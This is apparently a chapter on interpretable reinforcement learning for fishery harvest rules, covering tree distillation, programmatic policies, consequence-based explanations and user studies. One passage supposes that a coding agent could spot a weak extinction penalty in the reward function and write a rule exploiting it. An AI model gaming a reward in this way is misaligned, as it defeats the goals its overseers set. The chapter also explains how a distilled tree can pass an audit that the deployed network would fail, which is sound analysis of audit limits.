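The weights focus the tree on states where a wrong action has serious consequences. In Pong, the paddle's position hardly matters while the ball is far away, but it decides the point when the ball arrives. With the weights, a tree of 769 nodes played perfectly, while an earlier method without them needed 7,967 nodes.

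In a fishery the weights may not help much. For the invented stock from the first section, with γ = 0.95 and 620 tonnes of fish, the one-line policy yields a return of 2,495 tonnes, while the worst action, catching every fish, yields 620. The difference is 1,875 tonnes, the same as when the stock is 900 tonnes and close to the 1,746 when it is 100. Every state looks about equally critical because catching everything is disastrous in all of them. A developer would probably get more useful weights by considering only plausible catches.

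Networks trained with PPO, like those in the fishery studies, don't provide action values, so Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to each action. The weight then measures how strongly the network prefers one action to another, which is not quite the same as how much the choice matters.

VIPER comes with a performance bound. With high probability, at least one round produces a student (the imitating policy) for which

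return of student ≥ return of network − Tε − c

where T is the number of steps in an episode and c hardly grows with T. The error ε is the smallest average weighted error that any policy of the student's type could achieve on the collected states.

Strictly, the bound applies only to Q-DAgger, a closely related algorithm. The proof needs a convex error measure, which decision trees don't have, so for trees the method is only a heuristic, as the paper acknowledges. Even where the bound applies, it can be very weak. A small tree may be unable to imitate a complicated network closely, which makes ε large. The bound also treats every disagreement as if the student had taken the worst action. In a 200-year fishery, disagreeing with the network in two years could be enough to remove nearly all of the guarantee. Because the bound concerns only the return, an auditor can't use it to check whether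 the tree respects a closure limit.

Bastani and colleagues also give an example in which agreement with the network can be a misleading measure of a student's performance. In a row of states, the network walks left and steps down just before the end to collect a large reward. A slightly smaller reward lies at the far right. A student that always walks left agrees with the network in every state but one and earns nothing, while one that always walks right earns nearly as much as the network despite disagreeing with it almost everywhere.

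### What a smaller tree costs

Some tasks need much larger trees than others. Bastani and colleagues used a tree with three nodes, one question and two answers, to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. For HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged cheetah has to run, their tree scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes and would fill about 195 pages if printed at 50 lines a page.

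Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, limited their trees to 1,024 leaves, or 2,047 nodes. Some of their results were:

| Task | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 488 | 500 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 233 | 149 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walking) | 1,815 | 3,917 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |

On HalfCheetah, the tree kept 56% of the network's score, compared with 96% for the much larger tree of Bastani and colleagues. The two trees were also derived from different networks, so tree size may not explain the whole gap. The smaller tree's scores on HalfCheetah also varied more than its network's, with a standard deviation of 1,061 against 401, which may matter more than the lower average when the policy controls a physical machine.

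Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees. One of their methods counts how often each node is used, removes the least-used ones, and accepts the smaller tree if the score stays above a set minimum. On a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, pruning from 1,024 leaves to 32 reduced the score from 237 to 206, an acceptable loss for a tree that fits on a page. Removing one more leaf lowered it to 168. But the standard deviations were between 91 and 157, so some of these differences are probably due to chance, and the highest-scoring tree in a long series may have scored well partly by luck.

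Pruning branches by how often they are used is risky for an audit because a branch that closes the fishery at low stock may be used once in a thousand simulated years. Removing it would hardly affect the average catch, so the cut would pass the test on the score. Ringer and Tokic record every accepted cut and its effect on the score, which helps, but the auditor still has to check every action rule again on the pruned tree.

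The number of leaves in a tree is a convenient proxy for how readable a policy is. The benchmark that Ringer and Tokic adapted uses a policy's size and the time a computer needs to compute an action. These proxies are repeatable and easy to measure, but they leave out much of what makes a policy readable. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves takes only ten comparisons to use, so a person can follow any single decision without knowing what the whole tree does. Ringer and Tokic also point out that a larger tree with meaningful inputs can be easier to read than a smaller one.

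Readers need to understand a tree's inputs to judge its actions. Qian and colleagues asked people to work out a tree's action from values such as 15,111.683 for "Feature 12". A participant can get the right answer without knowing what Feature 12 is, but then can't say whether the action makes sense. A fishery tree is easier to judge because its likely readers already know what biomass and mean weight are. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes a test similar to Qian and colleagues' that recorded accuracy, response time and trust. The trust rating is the least useful of these to an auditor, because people can trust a tree that misdescribes the network it came from.

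### When the tree passes the audit but the network runs the system

If the tree replaces the network, whatever an auditor establishes about the tree applies to the deployed policy. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which extended VIPER to teams of agents, scored the trees on their own performance because "our goal is to deploy these policies, not the expert ones".

If the network stays in control, an audit of the tree proves nothing about the network. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a tree with 100 leaves from a network that switches connections in a power grid. The tree chose the network's preferred action in only 78.3% of test states. Agreement rose to 99.9% when a match among the top three choices was enough, but a rule can forbid one of those choices and allow the others. A forest of 100 trees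 with 190,628 nodes was far harder to read and agreed with the network less often, in 63.3% of states.

Higher fidelity would not solve the problem. If a network closes a fishery in 8 of 1,000 simulated years, a tree that never closes it still has a fidelity of 99.2%. A tree can also look safer than the network it copies. The single-species fishery network fishes heavily at stray points where the stock is very low, and a tree distilled from it could easily miss those points and show a clean closure limit. Simulated years seldom reach such low stocks, so a fidelity test on them would miss the points too, and the tree would pass the audit while the network could still fish a collapsing stock.

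A tree can also have faults that the network lacks. Bastani and colleagues used a solver to check a 31-node tree that played a simplified version of Pong, and found that the paddle could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The original network didn't fail in that case, though they couldn't tell whether it failed in others. They repaired the tree, but not the network, by adding a question at the top, and the solver then found no further failures in the tree.

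An auditor could carry a result from the tree over to the network only by showing that, for every observation o in the stated set,

|π(o) − tree(o)| ≤ δ

and that the tree obeys the rule with a margin of at least δ. But this requires proving something about the network in every state, which is the work the tree was supposed to avoid. Sampling is no substitute. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes a fidelity check on 20,000 held-out examples, for trees with about 1,800 to 4,200 questions. Even perfect agreement on that many examples would show only that the disagreement rate is below about 0.015% (the usual 95% bound) in states like those in the sample.

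A similar score doesn't show that a tree chooses the same actions as its teacher either. In Ringer and Tokic's experiment, the LunarLander tree scored 84 points higher than its teacher, so the two must have acted differently in some states.

### Searching for the best small tree

A developer who intends to deploy a small tree doesn't need it to resemble any network. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, search for the small tree with the highest return. They let x(s, a) stand for how often a policy takes action a in state s, counting later visits for less, and maximise

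Σ x(s, a) · R(s, a)

where R is the expected reward. One set of constraints makes the visits to each state consistent with the simulator's transition probabilities. Another forces x(s, a) to zero unless the tree would take action a in state s. If the solver finishes, it has proved that no tree of that size earns more.

The method was tested on 13 small tasks, with decision trees of at most seven questions. On eight of them, the tree performed close to the best possible policy of any size. On one navigation task, a tree with seven questions did as well as a 68-question tree that copied the optimal policy exactly. Given two hours per task, the method matched or beat VIPER on 11 of the 13 tasks, with both held to the same limit on tree size.

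In one task, an agent must cross a slippery frozen lake without falling into holes. On a scale where random moves score 0 and the optimal policy scores 1, the directly optimised tree scored 0.68 and VIPER's tree scored 0.19. The optimal policy often passed through the right-hand side of the lake, and VIPER used some of its tree's eight leaves to imitate what the policy did there. But the small tree never reached that side, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. A small harvest rule distilled from a network could likewise waste its capacity on fine adjustments to conditions that only the network's more elaborate management would create.

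Direct optimisation needs a complete table of transition probabilities, while VIPER needs only a simulator. Direct optimisation also slows down quickly as the number of states grows. Vos and Verwer could prove optimality within two hours on seven tasks. On their largest task, a version of tic-tac-toe with 2,424 states, their tree scored 0.43 and VIPER's scored 0.80. A model of three fish stocks with ten levels each has 1,000 states, which is within the range they tested, but one with 51 levels each has 132,651, which is well outside it. The method therefore suits the reduced decision models that some ecologists use, but not a detailed ecosystem simulator.

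### Policies written as programs

A tree of this kind gives one fixed action per leaf, so it can only approximate a slope in steps. It needs 50 leaves to follow the rule "catch whatever exceeds 500 tonnes" to within 5 tonnes for stocks between 500 and 1,000 tonnes. A formula can express the same rule in one line, so researchers have also looked for policies in the form of formulas and short programs.

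*From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes several versions of this idea. PIRL, a 2018 method, uses a trained network to guide its search for a policy written in a specially designed programming language. The same year, other researchers applied genetic programming, which improves programs by repeated mutation and selection, to an industrial control benchmark. Deep symbolic policy search, from 2021, looks for compact control formulas.

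These methods can find only policies that the designer's chosen language can express. As *DiPRL* (2026) acknowledges, if the best strategy needs a loop and the language has none, the search may settle on a readable but suboptimal program. Allowing longer programs brings back the problem of policies that people can't easily read. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), a paper on industrial scheduling, reports that deeper programs can perform better but that people struggle to understand large ones, and limits programs to a depth of four.

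Language models can write a policy in ordinary Python, which has removed the need for a special language. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, had a model write policies, run them, look at images of the results and revise the code. The programs performed about as well as PPO on a lunar landing task and a car-racing task. Each program came with a short statement of its design intent. Like any code comment, that statement may be wrong, so an auditor should check what the code does.

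*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar search to produce a 59-line lunar landing program. The program landed successfully in 70% of episodes, against 60% for a PPO network with about 10,000 parameters, but its average reward was lower, at 144 against 214. If the success rates come from the study's usual ten evaluation episodes, the difference is a single landing. The lower average reward is more worrying, because a success requires a reward of at least 200, so the unsuccessful 30% of episodes averaged at most 12. Guo and colleagues say that the program tends to either succeed decisively or fail completely.

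The same study prints a simplified excerpt of the program, which divides the descent into three phases. Close to the ground, the excerpt brakes if the craft is falling faster than 0.2 and otherwise steers by horizontal position alone, so it does not correct a tilt just before touchdown. A reader can spot this in a minute and then check the full program, which handles more cases, to see whether it is a real fault. An auditor who had only the network would have to think of testing for it.

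More recent programs score higher. *Code to Control* (2026) reports that programs written by a language model beat PPO on all six Atari games tested, though the PPO networks were trained for only 100,000 steps. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues gave a coding agent running on GPT-6 Astra the source code of each task's simulator. The agent worked out a policy from the code, tested it and revised it. Across a varied set of benchmarks, its programs matched or outperformed standard reinforcement learning with far less simulated experience. The finished program runs without the language model, so an auditor has a fixed file to examine.

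None of these benchmarks is a fishery, but fishery simulators are also source code, and the three-species model has only three equations. I expect the approach to work well there. The program would still inherit every error in the simulator. A coding agent could also read in the reward function that the penalty for an extinction is only 100/t and write a rule that exploits this, though the rule would be visible in the code.

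Policies written as code can also become unreadable. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) had a coding agent write policies for many games and robot tasks. The HalfCheetah program averaged a score of 11,837, in the range of common deep reinforcement-learning results, but it also searches for good movements at each step by simulating a short way ahead, so nobody could work out its next action by hand. Weng warns that an 80-line program whose lines all affect one another can be harder to maintain than a well-organised 500-line one, and that programs that only gain new rules turn into a "big ball of mud".

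### Five rules for Alberta's walleye

Montealegre-Mora and colleagues compare readable rules with networks in a fairly realistic model of a walleye fishery. The model has 20 age classes, and the number of young fish each year depends on the spawning stock and on chance. In most years, chance multiplies the number by a factor near 1, but in about 2.5% of years the factor is between 10 and 30. For a given spawning stock, these rare years supply about a third of all young fish. Half the fish are exposed to anglers by age five, but half are not mature until age six, so heavy fishing can remove a generation before it has bred much.

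The researchers compared five rules, each of which sets the exploitation rate, the share of catchable fish taken in a year:

- A constant rate, with one number to choose.
- The Canadian default precautionary rule, with its closure limit and maximum rate calculated from the results of the best constant rate.
- A tuned precautionary rule, which has the same shape but three freely chosen numbers.
- A network that receives the biomass reading, with about 2,750 parameters.
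- A network that receives biomass and mean fish weight, with about 18,300 parameters.

They tuned each simple rule by trying 70 settings and averaging the results of 250 simulated 1,000-year episodes for each setting. They trained each network for six million simulated years, which took a little under two hours.

They did all this for three objectives. One was total yield. Another was risk-averse and scored each year's yield raised to the power 0.6, which rewards steady catches. Two years with yields of 0.25 score 0.87 in total, while a yield of 0.5 followed by nothing scores 0.66. The third, for trophy fishing, counted only fish older than ten. These are the average scores over 500 new episodes:

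| Rule | Yield | Risk-averse | Trophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 237.3 | 400.6 | 96.4 |
| Canadian default | 228.6 | 364.6 | 91.3 |
| Tuned precautionary | 252.8 | 401.7 | 88.5 |
| Network, biomass only | 250.3 | 402.4 | 92.7 |
| Network, biomass and weight | 249.5 | 391.3 | 126.9 |

For yield, the tuned rule needs three numbers: a lower biomass of 0.422 kilograms per hectare, an upper biomass of 2.132 and a maximum rate of 0.633. Below the lower figure the fishery closes, above the upper figure the rate is 63.3%, and in between it rises in a straight line. At a biomass of 1.0, the rate is

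(1.0 − 0.422) / (2.132 − 0.422) × 0.633 = 0.338 × 0.633 = 0.214

or about 21%. The same arithmetic gives the rate at any other biomass, and the other simple rules are just as easy to work out:

| Biomass reading (kg per hectare) | Constant rate | Canadian default | Tuned precautionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 13% | 0% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 13% | 5% | 21% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 13% | 40% |
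| 2.2 | 13% | 13% | 63% |

The tuned rule allows fishing at biomass levels between 0.422 and about 0.725, where the Canadian default would close the fishery, so an agency bound by the default limit could not adopt it unchanged. The rule is also sensitive to survey errors: each extra 0.1 in the biomass reading adds 3.7 percentage points to the rate, so a reading 10% too high at a true biomass of 1.0 raises the rate from 21% to 25%. An auditor can work out both facts from the rule itself, but would need to run a set of queries for each question to learn the same about the networks.

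For the yield and risk-averse objectives, the best simple rule scored as well as either network, and for steady catches a single number was enough. The researchers expected the mean-weight reading to help with every objective and were surprised that it didn't help with these two.

Under the trophy objective, however, the two-input network scored 32% more than the constant rate, so an agency that insisted on one of the tested simple rules would give up about a quarter of the value. Most of this advantage seems to come from the second input, mean weight, because the network that received only biomass scored 92.7, slightly below the constant rate. None of the simple rules used mean weight, because no standard rule combines it with biomass. The two-input network tends to delay heavy fishing until a big generation has grown, which suggests a readable rule with a threshold for mean weight. The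 study didn't test such a rule, but a small decision tree distilled from the network would be a natural first attempt.

In the trophy column, the "optimised" precautionary rule scored 88.5, below the Canadian default's 91.3. The default is one setting of the same rule's three numbers, so the tuned version should score at least as well. With 500 episodes each, chance is a very unlikely explanation, so the search must have missed better settings. Similarly, the biomass-only network did worse than a constant rate, even though a network can represent a constant rate. Before accepting that a complicated policy beats the simple alternatives, an auditor should check that the alternatives were tuned properly.

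### Different rules with the same yield

At a biomass of 2.2, the tuned rule takes nearly five times as much as the constant rate, yet its total yield over 1,000 years is only about 7% higher. That difference is still real, as is the gap between the tuned rule and the Canadian default, which yields 10% less. Each average comes from 500 episodes and is accurate to within about two points. The researchers treat such scores as essentially equal because they lie within one standard deviation of each other, but that standard deviation, about 25, measures how much episodes vary rather than how uncertain the averages are. The tuned rule and the two networks are within about three points of one another, even though the two-input network fishes in pulses and the tuned rule is much steadier.

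When several policies achieve the same return, the return can't justify choosing one over the others. An agency that defends this year's quota by saying that its network maximises yield hasn't explained the quota, because another policy with the same yield would have set a different one. The network's choices may depend on little more than chance variation in its training.

The tie also lets the agency pick the rule that people can read, or the one that keeps catches steady or closes the fishery earlier, with little or no loss of yield. A developer who claims that only a network is good enough should therefore have to show how much worse the best readable rule performs, as the trophy results do for the rules tested there.

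The scores are equal only in this simulator, where survey errors average out. If the survey overestimated biomass by 15% every year, the tuned rule would take 27% of the catchable fish instead of 21% at a true biomass of 1.0, while the constant rate would stay at 13%. The study doesn't report how the five rules compare under such a bias, but anyone could test this with the published simulator.

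## Explaining a decision by its expected consequences

A readable rule lets a fishery council see how this year's quota follows from the survey, but not why a larger quota would have been worse, because that depends on how each quota would affect the fish in later years. Several methods therefore explain a decision by predicting its consequences. They work for a decision tree as well as a neural network, since they need only the policy's actions and a way to predict what follows.

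### Simulating both choices

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) proposes comparing what the policy does (the *fact*) with what the questioner expected instead (the *foil*). The method simulates both from the same state and reports the consequences that differ. If there is no explicit model of how the system responds to actions, the method can use a learned one.

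In the invented fishery from the first section, a council member might ask why the policy sets a catch of 120 tonnes rather than 300 when the stock is 620 tonnes. The answer depends on whether the member means 300 tonnes once or every year. A single catch of 300 tonnes closes the fishery for a year, but the stock soon recovers. If the fleet takes 300 tonnes every year, the stock falls to 429 tonnes in the second year and 185 in the third, and the fleet then catches every remaining fish.

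So the auditor has to settle how long the foil lasts. Van der Waa and colleagues build a foil policy by adding a bonus to the action values:

Q_foil(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Q_bonus(s, a)

The bonus rewards the actions the questioner asked about and shrinks in states far from the current one, so the foil policy gradually returns to the original. In a pilot survey of 82 people, participants tended to prefer explanations of a whole policy to those of a single action, though the survey measured only their preferences.

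Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, use a shorter foil. Their program, COViz, makes a simulated car take its second-best action once, returns control to the policy for the next few steps, and shows both paths in one video. They acknowledge that a single deviation is often negligible or easy to reverse. The second-best action is also a poor foil for a quota, because the second-best choice after 120 tonnes might be about 121. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the same difficulty for insulin doses, which can also take any value. For a fishery, the natural foils are last year's quota and the quota the fleet requested.

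### The smallest change that alters the action

A *counterfactual state* answers a related question, which is how different the survey would have to be for the policy to act differently. The auditor looks for the reading o′ that minimises

distance(o, o′), subject to π(o′) being the other action.

Almost any change in the survey alters a quota slightly, so the auditor has to name a target outcome, such as closure. Suppose a policy closes the fishery below an estimated 200 tonnes, and this year's estimate is 207. An estimate just over 7 tonnes (about 3.4%) lower would have closed it. If the survey's typical error is 10%, the council would probably want to know that the decision to open rests on a difference the survey can't detect.

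When there are several readings, the nearest counterfactual depends on how the auditor weighs a change of one tonne in biomass against a change of one gram in mean weight. The auditor can reasonably divide each change by the survey error for that reading. The changed readings must also be possible together, or the counterfactual may describe a stock that could not exist.

Counterfactual states involve no forecast, so simulator errors don't affect them. Without a forecast, though, they can locate a closure limit but can't show whether it is a good one. Saulières notes that reinforcement-learning researchers have used them relatively little.

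### Splitting the value of a quota

A simulation of two quotas can produce hundreds of numbers. *Reward decomposition* condenses them into one number per objective, whereas the Shapley outcome scores described earlier divide the return among the inputs. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, write the reward as a sum of components, such as catch and collapse, so that the action value is also a sum:

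Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here Q_c(s, a) is the return from component c alone after taking action a and then following the policy. The explanation for choosing a₁ over a₂ is the list of differences

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

In an invented example, a policy sets a fishing quota of 400 tonnes when the fleet asked for 500. Each tonne caught adds one point, a collapse of the fish stock subtracts 3,000, and harm to the fish's predators subtracts a smaller amount. The simulated chance of collapse is 10% at 400 tonnes and 13% at 500.

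| Component | 400 tonnes | 500 tonnes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch, this year and later | 5,200 | 5,260 | −60 |
| Collapse risk | −300 | −390 | +90 |
| Effects on other species | −150 | −170 | +20 |
| **Total** | **4,750** | **4,700** | **+50** |

A table like this becomes hard to take in with ten components. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the reduction in collapse risk is enough, so the agency could leave out the predators and tell the fleet that the lower quota gives up 60 points of catch to avoid 90 points of collapse risk.

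The table also shows how far the decision depends on the value somebody put on a collapse. If the policy stays the same and the penalty changes, 400 tonnes remains the better choice as long as

0.03 × penalty + 20 > 60

which means a penalty above about 1,333 points. A fleet that disputes the figure of 3,000 would have to argue for less than half of it. The components can also be groups of people instead of objectives, if the simulator records who catches what.

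A PPO network has no action values to split, but an auditor can estimate the components by simulation. The auditor sets the quota to 400 in the first year, lets the policy decide afterwards, adds up each component, and repeats this with 500. With 200 independent runs per quota, the standard error of the difference in collapse risk is about 3.2 percentage points, which is larger than the difference itself. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 2,000 runs per quota, or fewer if the auditor simulates both quotas with the same sequence of good and bad breeding years.

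### Summaries built from critical states

These methods explain one decision. To describe a whole policy, a *policy summary* shows what it does in a few states where the choice matters most. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a method called HIGHLIGHTS, which runs the policy many times and picks the states with the highest importance:

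I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum are over all available actions. For Pac-Man, they replaced the worst action with the second-best one and skipped states that closely resembled those already chosen.

Neither version suits quotas. The worst quota is always to catch every fish, so nearly every state looks critical, as it did with the VIPER weights. Because the second-best quota is almost identical to the best, comparing those two makes no state look critical. A more useful measure is the loss from repeating last year's catch. In the invented fishery with γ = 0.95, repeating a catch of 125 tonnes loses less than a tonne when the stock is 620 tonnes, but 45 tonnes when disease has reduced the stock to 300. A summary for the council based on this measure would therefore include the year of the disease.

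Amitai and colleagues measure importance by where the two simulated paths end up:

I(s) = |V(state after k steps, fact) − V(state after k steps, foil)|

V is the return the policy expects from a state onwards. The importance of the choice between 120 and 300 tonnes is 195 tonnes after one step and zero from the third step on, because the stock has recovered by then. The study of simulated cars used seven steps. Using seven steps for the fishery would leave a decision that closes it for a year out of the summary.

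HIGHLIGHTS also draws only on states that the policy visits in simulation, so its summary would miss the heavy fishing that the single-species network produces at very low stock sizes.

### How a clear explanation can be wrong

The quota table is easy to follow even if its numbers are wrong. If the true chance of collapse at 500 tonnes is 11% instead of 13%, the lower quota's advantage on collapse risk falls from 90 points to 30, and 500 tonnes becomes the better choice by 10 points. A simulator with a slightly pessimistic growth rate could easily produce such an error. Running it more times would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

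Learned value estimates can also be wrong when the simulator is perfect. Juozapaitis and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which an agent walks around cliffs to reach a treasure. One training method, called HRA, learns each component as if the agent cared about nothing else. Its target for component c is

r_c + γ · max Q_c(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The trained agent stood directly below the treasure and walked into a wall until the game ended. Its component for gold predicted that it would go on to collect some gold bars, which would have been the right plan for an agent that wanted only gold. The agent never did this, so a bar chart of its components would have described a future that was not going to happen.

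Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend an alternative that first finds the action a⁺ with the highest total over all components, then uses r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a⁺) for each component. They proved that this converges to the correct components when the values are stored in a table. They also tested it with neural networks on the cliff game, where they could compute the true values, and the error fell almost to zero.

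In a fishery, HRA would make this year's quota look safer than it is, because its collapse component would be computed as if the manager will do everything possible from next year on to prevent a collapse. An auditor should ask which method produced a decomposition and compare a few of its values with totals from simulations of the actual policy.

That comparison can't reveal errors in the simulator, but an explanation based on consequences is partly a forecast, which the agency can check later. If the agency records the biomass it expects after each quota, it can compare that figure with the next survey. With a 10% survey error, one year's comparison is weak evidence, but averaging over ten years reduces the error to about 3%, small enough to detect a persistent bias of 10%. But the agency can check only the forecast for the quota it chose, because it can't observe what would have happened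 with a quota of 500 tonnes.

### xSRL

Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, apply these ideas to safety. For a finished policy, they train one network to estimate the future reward of each action, Q_task(s, a), and another to estimate the future cost of breaking safety constraints, Q_risk(s, a). They also group similar states into clusters and draw a map of the policy, with arrows for its actions and the average reward and risk beside each cluster. A state is safety-critical if the policy's action there has a Q_risk above a set threshold.

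In the main experiment, a policy steered towards a goal past obstacles. The researchers used the map to find the high-risk clusters and forced the policy to take harmful actions there. Doing this half the time reduced the policy's safety by about 72%. Without retraining the policy, they then added a shield that replaces any action whose Q_risk is too high with one from a separate safety policy. The shield made the policy much safer under the same attack. But the shield and the map rely on the same risk estimates, so where an estimate is too low, the shield allows the action and the map doesn't show the risk.

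The map was not very faithful to the policy. It predicted the policy's action correctly 63% of the time without an attack, 43% under attack, and between 32% and 34% for three versions with added safety methods. The normalised error of its risk values ranged from 33% to 63% across the five cases. The paper's introduction gives the error as less than 33.5%, but it was that low in only one case.

Shefin and colleagues also tested the explanations on 270 people in nine groups of 30. Each group saw one of three explanations (the values alone, the map alone, or the two combined as xSRL) for one of three patched policies. Participants had to predict the agent's action in a risky state, give the reason for it, and say whether the agent would reach its goal safely.

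| Explanation | Correct, no safety patch | Correct, with safety patch |
|---|---|---|
| Values alone | 48% | 69% |
| Map alone | 60% | 74% |
| xSRL | 60% | 77% |

Adding the risk values to the map made no difference for unpatched agents. The small gain for patched agents is uncertain because the separate results for the map alone (80%, 40% and 73%) average 64%, not the published 74%, so one of these figures must be wrong.

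Participants were also asked to choose the safer of two agents, one patched and one not. For the policy with the best safety record, 12 of 30 people chose correctly with the values alone, fewer than the 15 expected from guessing. 25 chose correctly with the map alone, and 21 did with xSRL. Because all participants had watched videos of the agent failing under attack and then succeeding with a patch, and every group received an explanation, the study can't show how much any of the explanations helped.

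### What people learn from explanations

Moll and Dorsch (2025), in *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning*, found that studies published between 2017 and 2025 rarely measure whether explanations improve decisions. They also distinguish methods that state an explanation outright from those that provide cues, such as a video, and leave users to infer the reasoning. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that researchers often ask users how confident they feel or how well they understood, which measures opinions rather than whether the explanation worked.

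In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Every participant answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, and guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

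| Explanation | Correct | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The two methods that look ahead did best, which supports explaining decisions by their consequences. But the reward forecast's score came mostly from one goal. The agent that tried to lose a life was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus sign. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance.

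People felt they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the video, although it barely helped them. They were confident or highly confident in 220 of their 400 answers about it, and about 28% of those answers were right. Even with the video, participants recognised the agent that was trying to die only 45 times in 100, and 21 times they mistook it for one trying to survive. An auditor who has to spot a policy with the wrong objective faces a similar task. Towers and colleagues note that some participants found the instructions confusing, which may have lowered the scores.

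They also report similar results from a study of counterfactual states by Huber and colleagues. The team used image-generating networks to show the smallest visual change that would make a Pac-Man agent act differently, then asked people which rewards the agent valued most. Participants did poorly but were confident in their answers.

Amitai and colleagues found that combining explanations can help. They trained three simulated drivers that gave different priorities to changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, then asked people which of these each driver prioritized more. In the first study, 115 people each saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw every type except the plain summary.

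| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study | Satisfaction, first study (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of important states only | 31% | not tested | 5.40 |
| Video of both paths | 42% | 40% | 4.90 |
| Decomposed reward bars | 45% | 48% | 5.06 |
| Video and bars together | 64% | 63% | 5.29 |

The combination did clearly better than either explanation alone in both studies, but satisfaction ratings did not reflect this. The plain summary had the highest rating and the lowest accuracy, although the differences in satisfaction were not statistically significant. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked the video first, though it had produced the fewest correct answers, and 26 ranked the combination last. The paper describes the video and the bars as better than guessing, but its sample question offers two answers, so guessing would score 50% on it.

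In two further experiments, on driving and Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues found that reward bars helped people identify an agent's priorities more than HIGHLIGHTS summaries did. The summaries helped in Pac-Man, mainly when agents had similar priorities. The agents learned their reward components with HRA, whose values may not match what the agent later does. The bars were still accurate enough to show which reward an agent valued most, but an auditor estimating the size of a collapse risk needs much more accurate values.

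Contrastive explanations do not always make a policy easier to follow. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, gave people decision trees that described how an agent moves through a maze. Some trees described the whole policy, and others only where it differed from a simple rule that participants had memorised. When the full trees were no larger than the contrastive ones, they worked better on at least one measure. When they were about twice as large, the two did equally well. The researchers excluded 36 of their 87 recruits for failing the practice questions, so the results describe people who are comfortable with such trees. The findings suggest that a fishery council should publish the whole harvest rule if it is short, instead of a list of changes from last year's.

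In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a study of teams of agents, participants' preferences were also a poor guide to how much an explanation helped them. A new kind of summary helped the 20 participants answer questions about how the agents coordinated, but they showed only a limited preference for it over a familiar flowchart.

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers who had just learned about a game or a driving simulator. Fishery scientists know far more about fish than these participants knew about the agents, so they may notice an implausible forecast that a newcomer would accept. An agency could test this in a small trial by showing its advisers twenty quota explanations like the table above, half of them with a collapse risk from a simulator with the wrong growth rate, and counting how many of the faulty ones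 they reject.

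## Testing a policy for bias

An adviser who rejects every faulty forecast can still overlook whom a quota harms. A policy may keep the fish stock healthy, with a good reason for each decision, and still close the same village's fishing ground year after year.

*Bias* has two meanings here. An estimate is biased if it errs in the same direction on average:

bias = average estimate − true value

A survey that overestimates the stock by 15% every year is biased in this sense. A policy is biased in the other sense if it burdens one community or species more than another. Either kind of bias can occur alone. If a survey overestimates the stock on every ground by 15%, all the villages may suffer equally, while estimates that are right on average can still lead to very unequal closures.

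An unequal burden can be fair, since one fishing ground may hold fewer fish. The auditor can measure the difference and find its cause, but the agency has to decide whether the cause justifies the difference.

### Where bias enters

| Part of the problem | How it can burden one group |
|---|---|
| State | A single biomass figure for the whole coast doesn't show that one village's ground is nearly empty |
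| Actions | A policy that can only open or close the whole fishery can't spare a village whose own ground is healthy |
| Reward | A tonne landed counts the same for a company with ten trawlers and a family with one boat |
| Simulator | A growth rate measured on one ground leads to overfishing where fish grow more slowly |
| Historical data | Logbooks that cover mainly large boats understate what small boats catch |
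| Monitoring | A remote ground gets fewer survey hauls, so its estimates are noisier |

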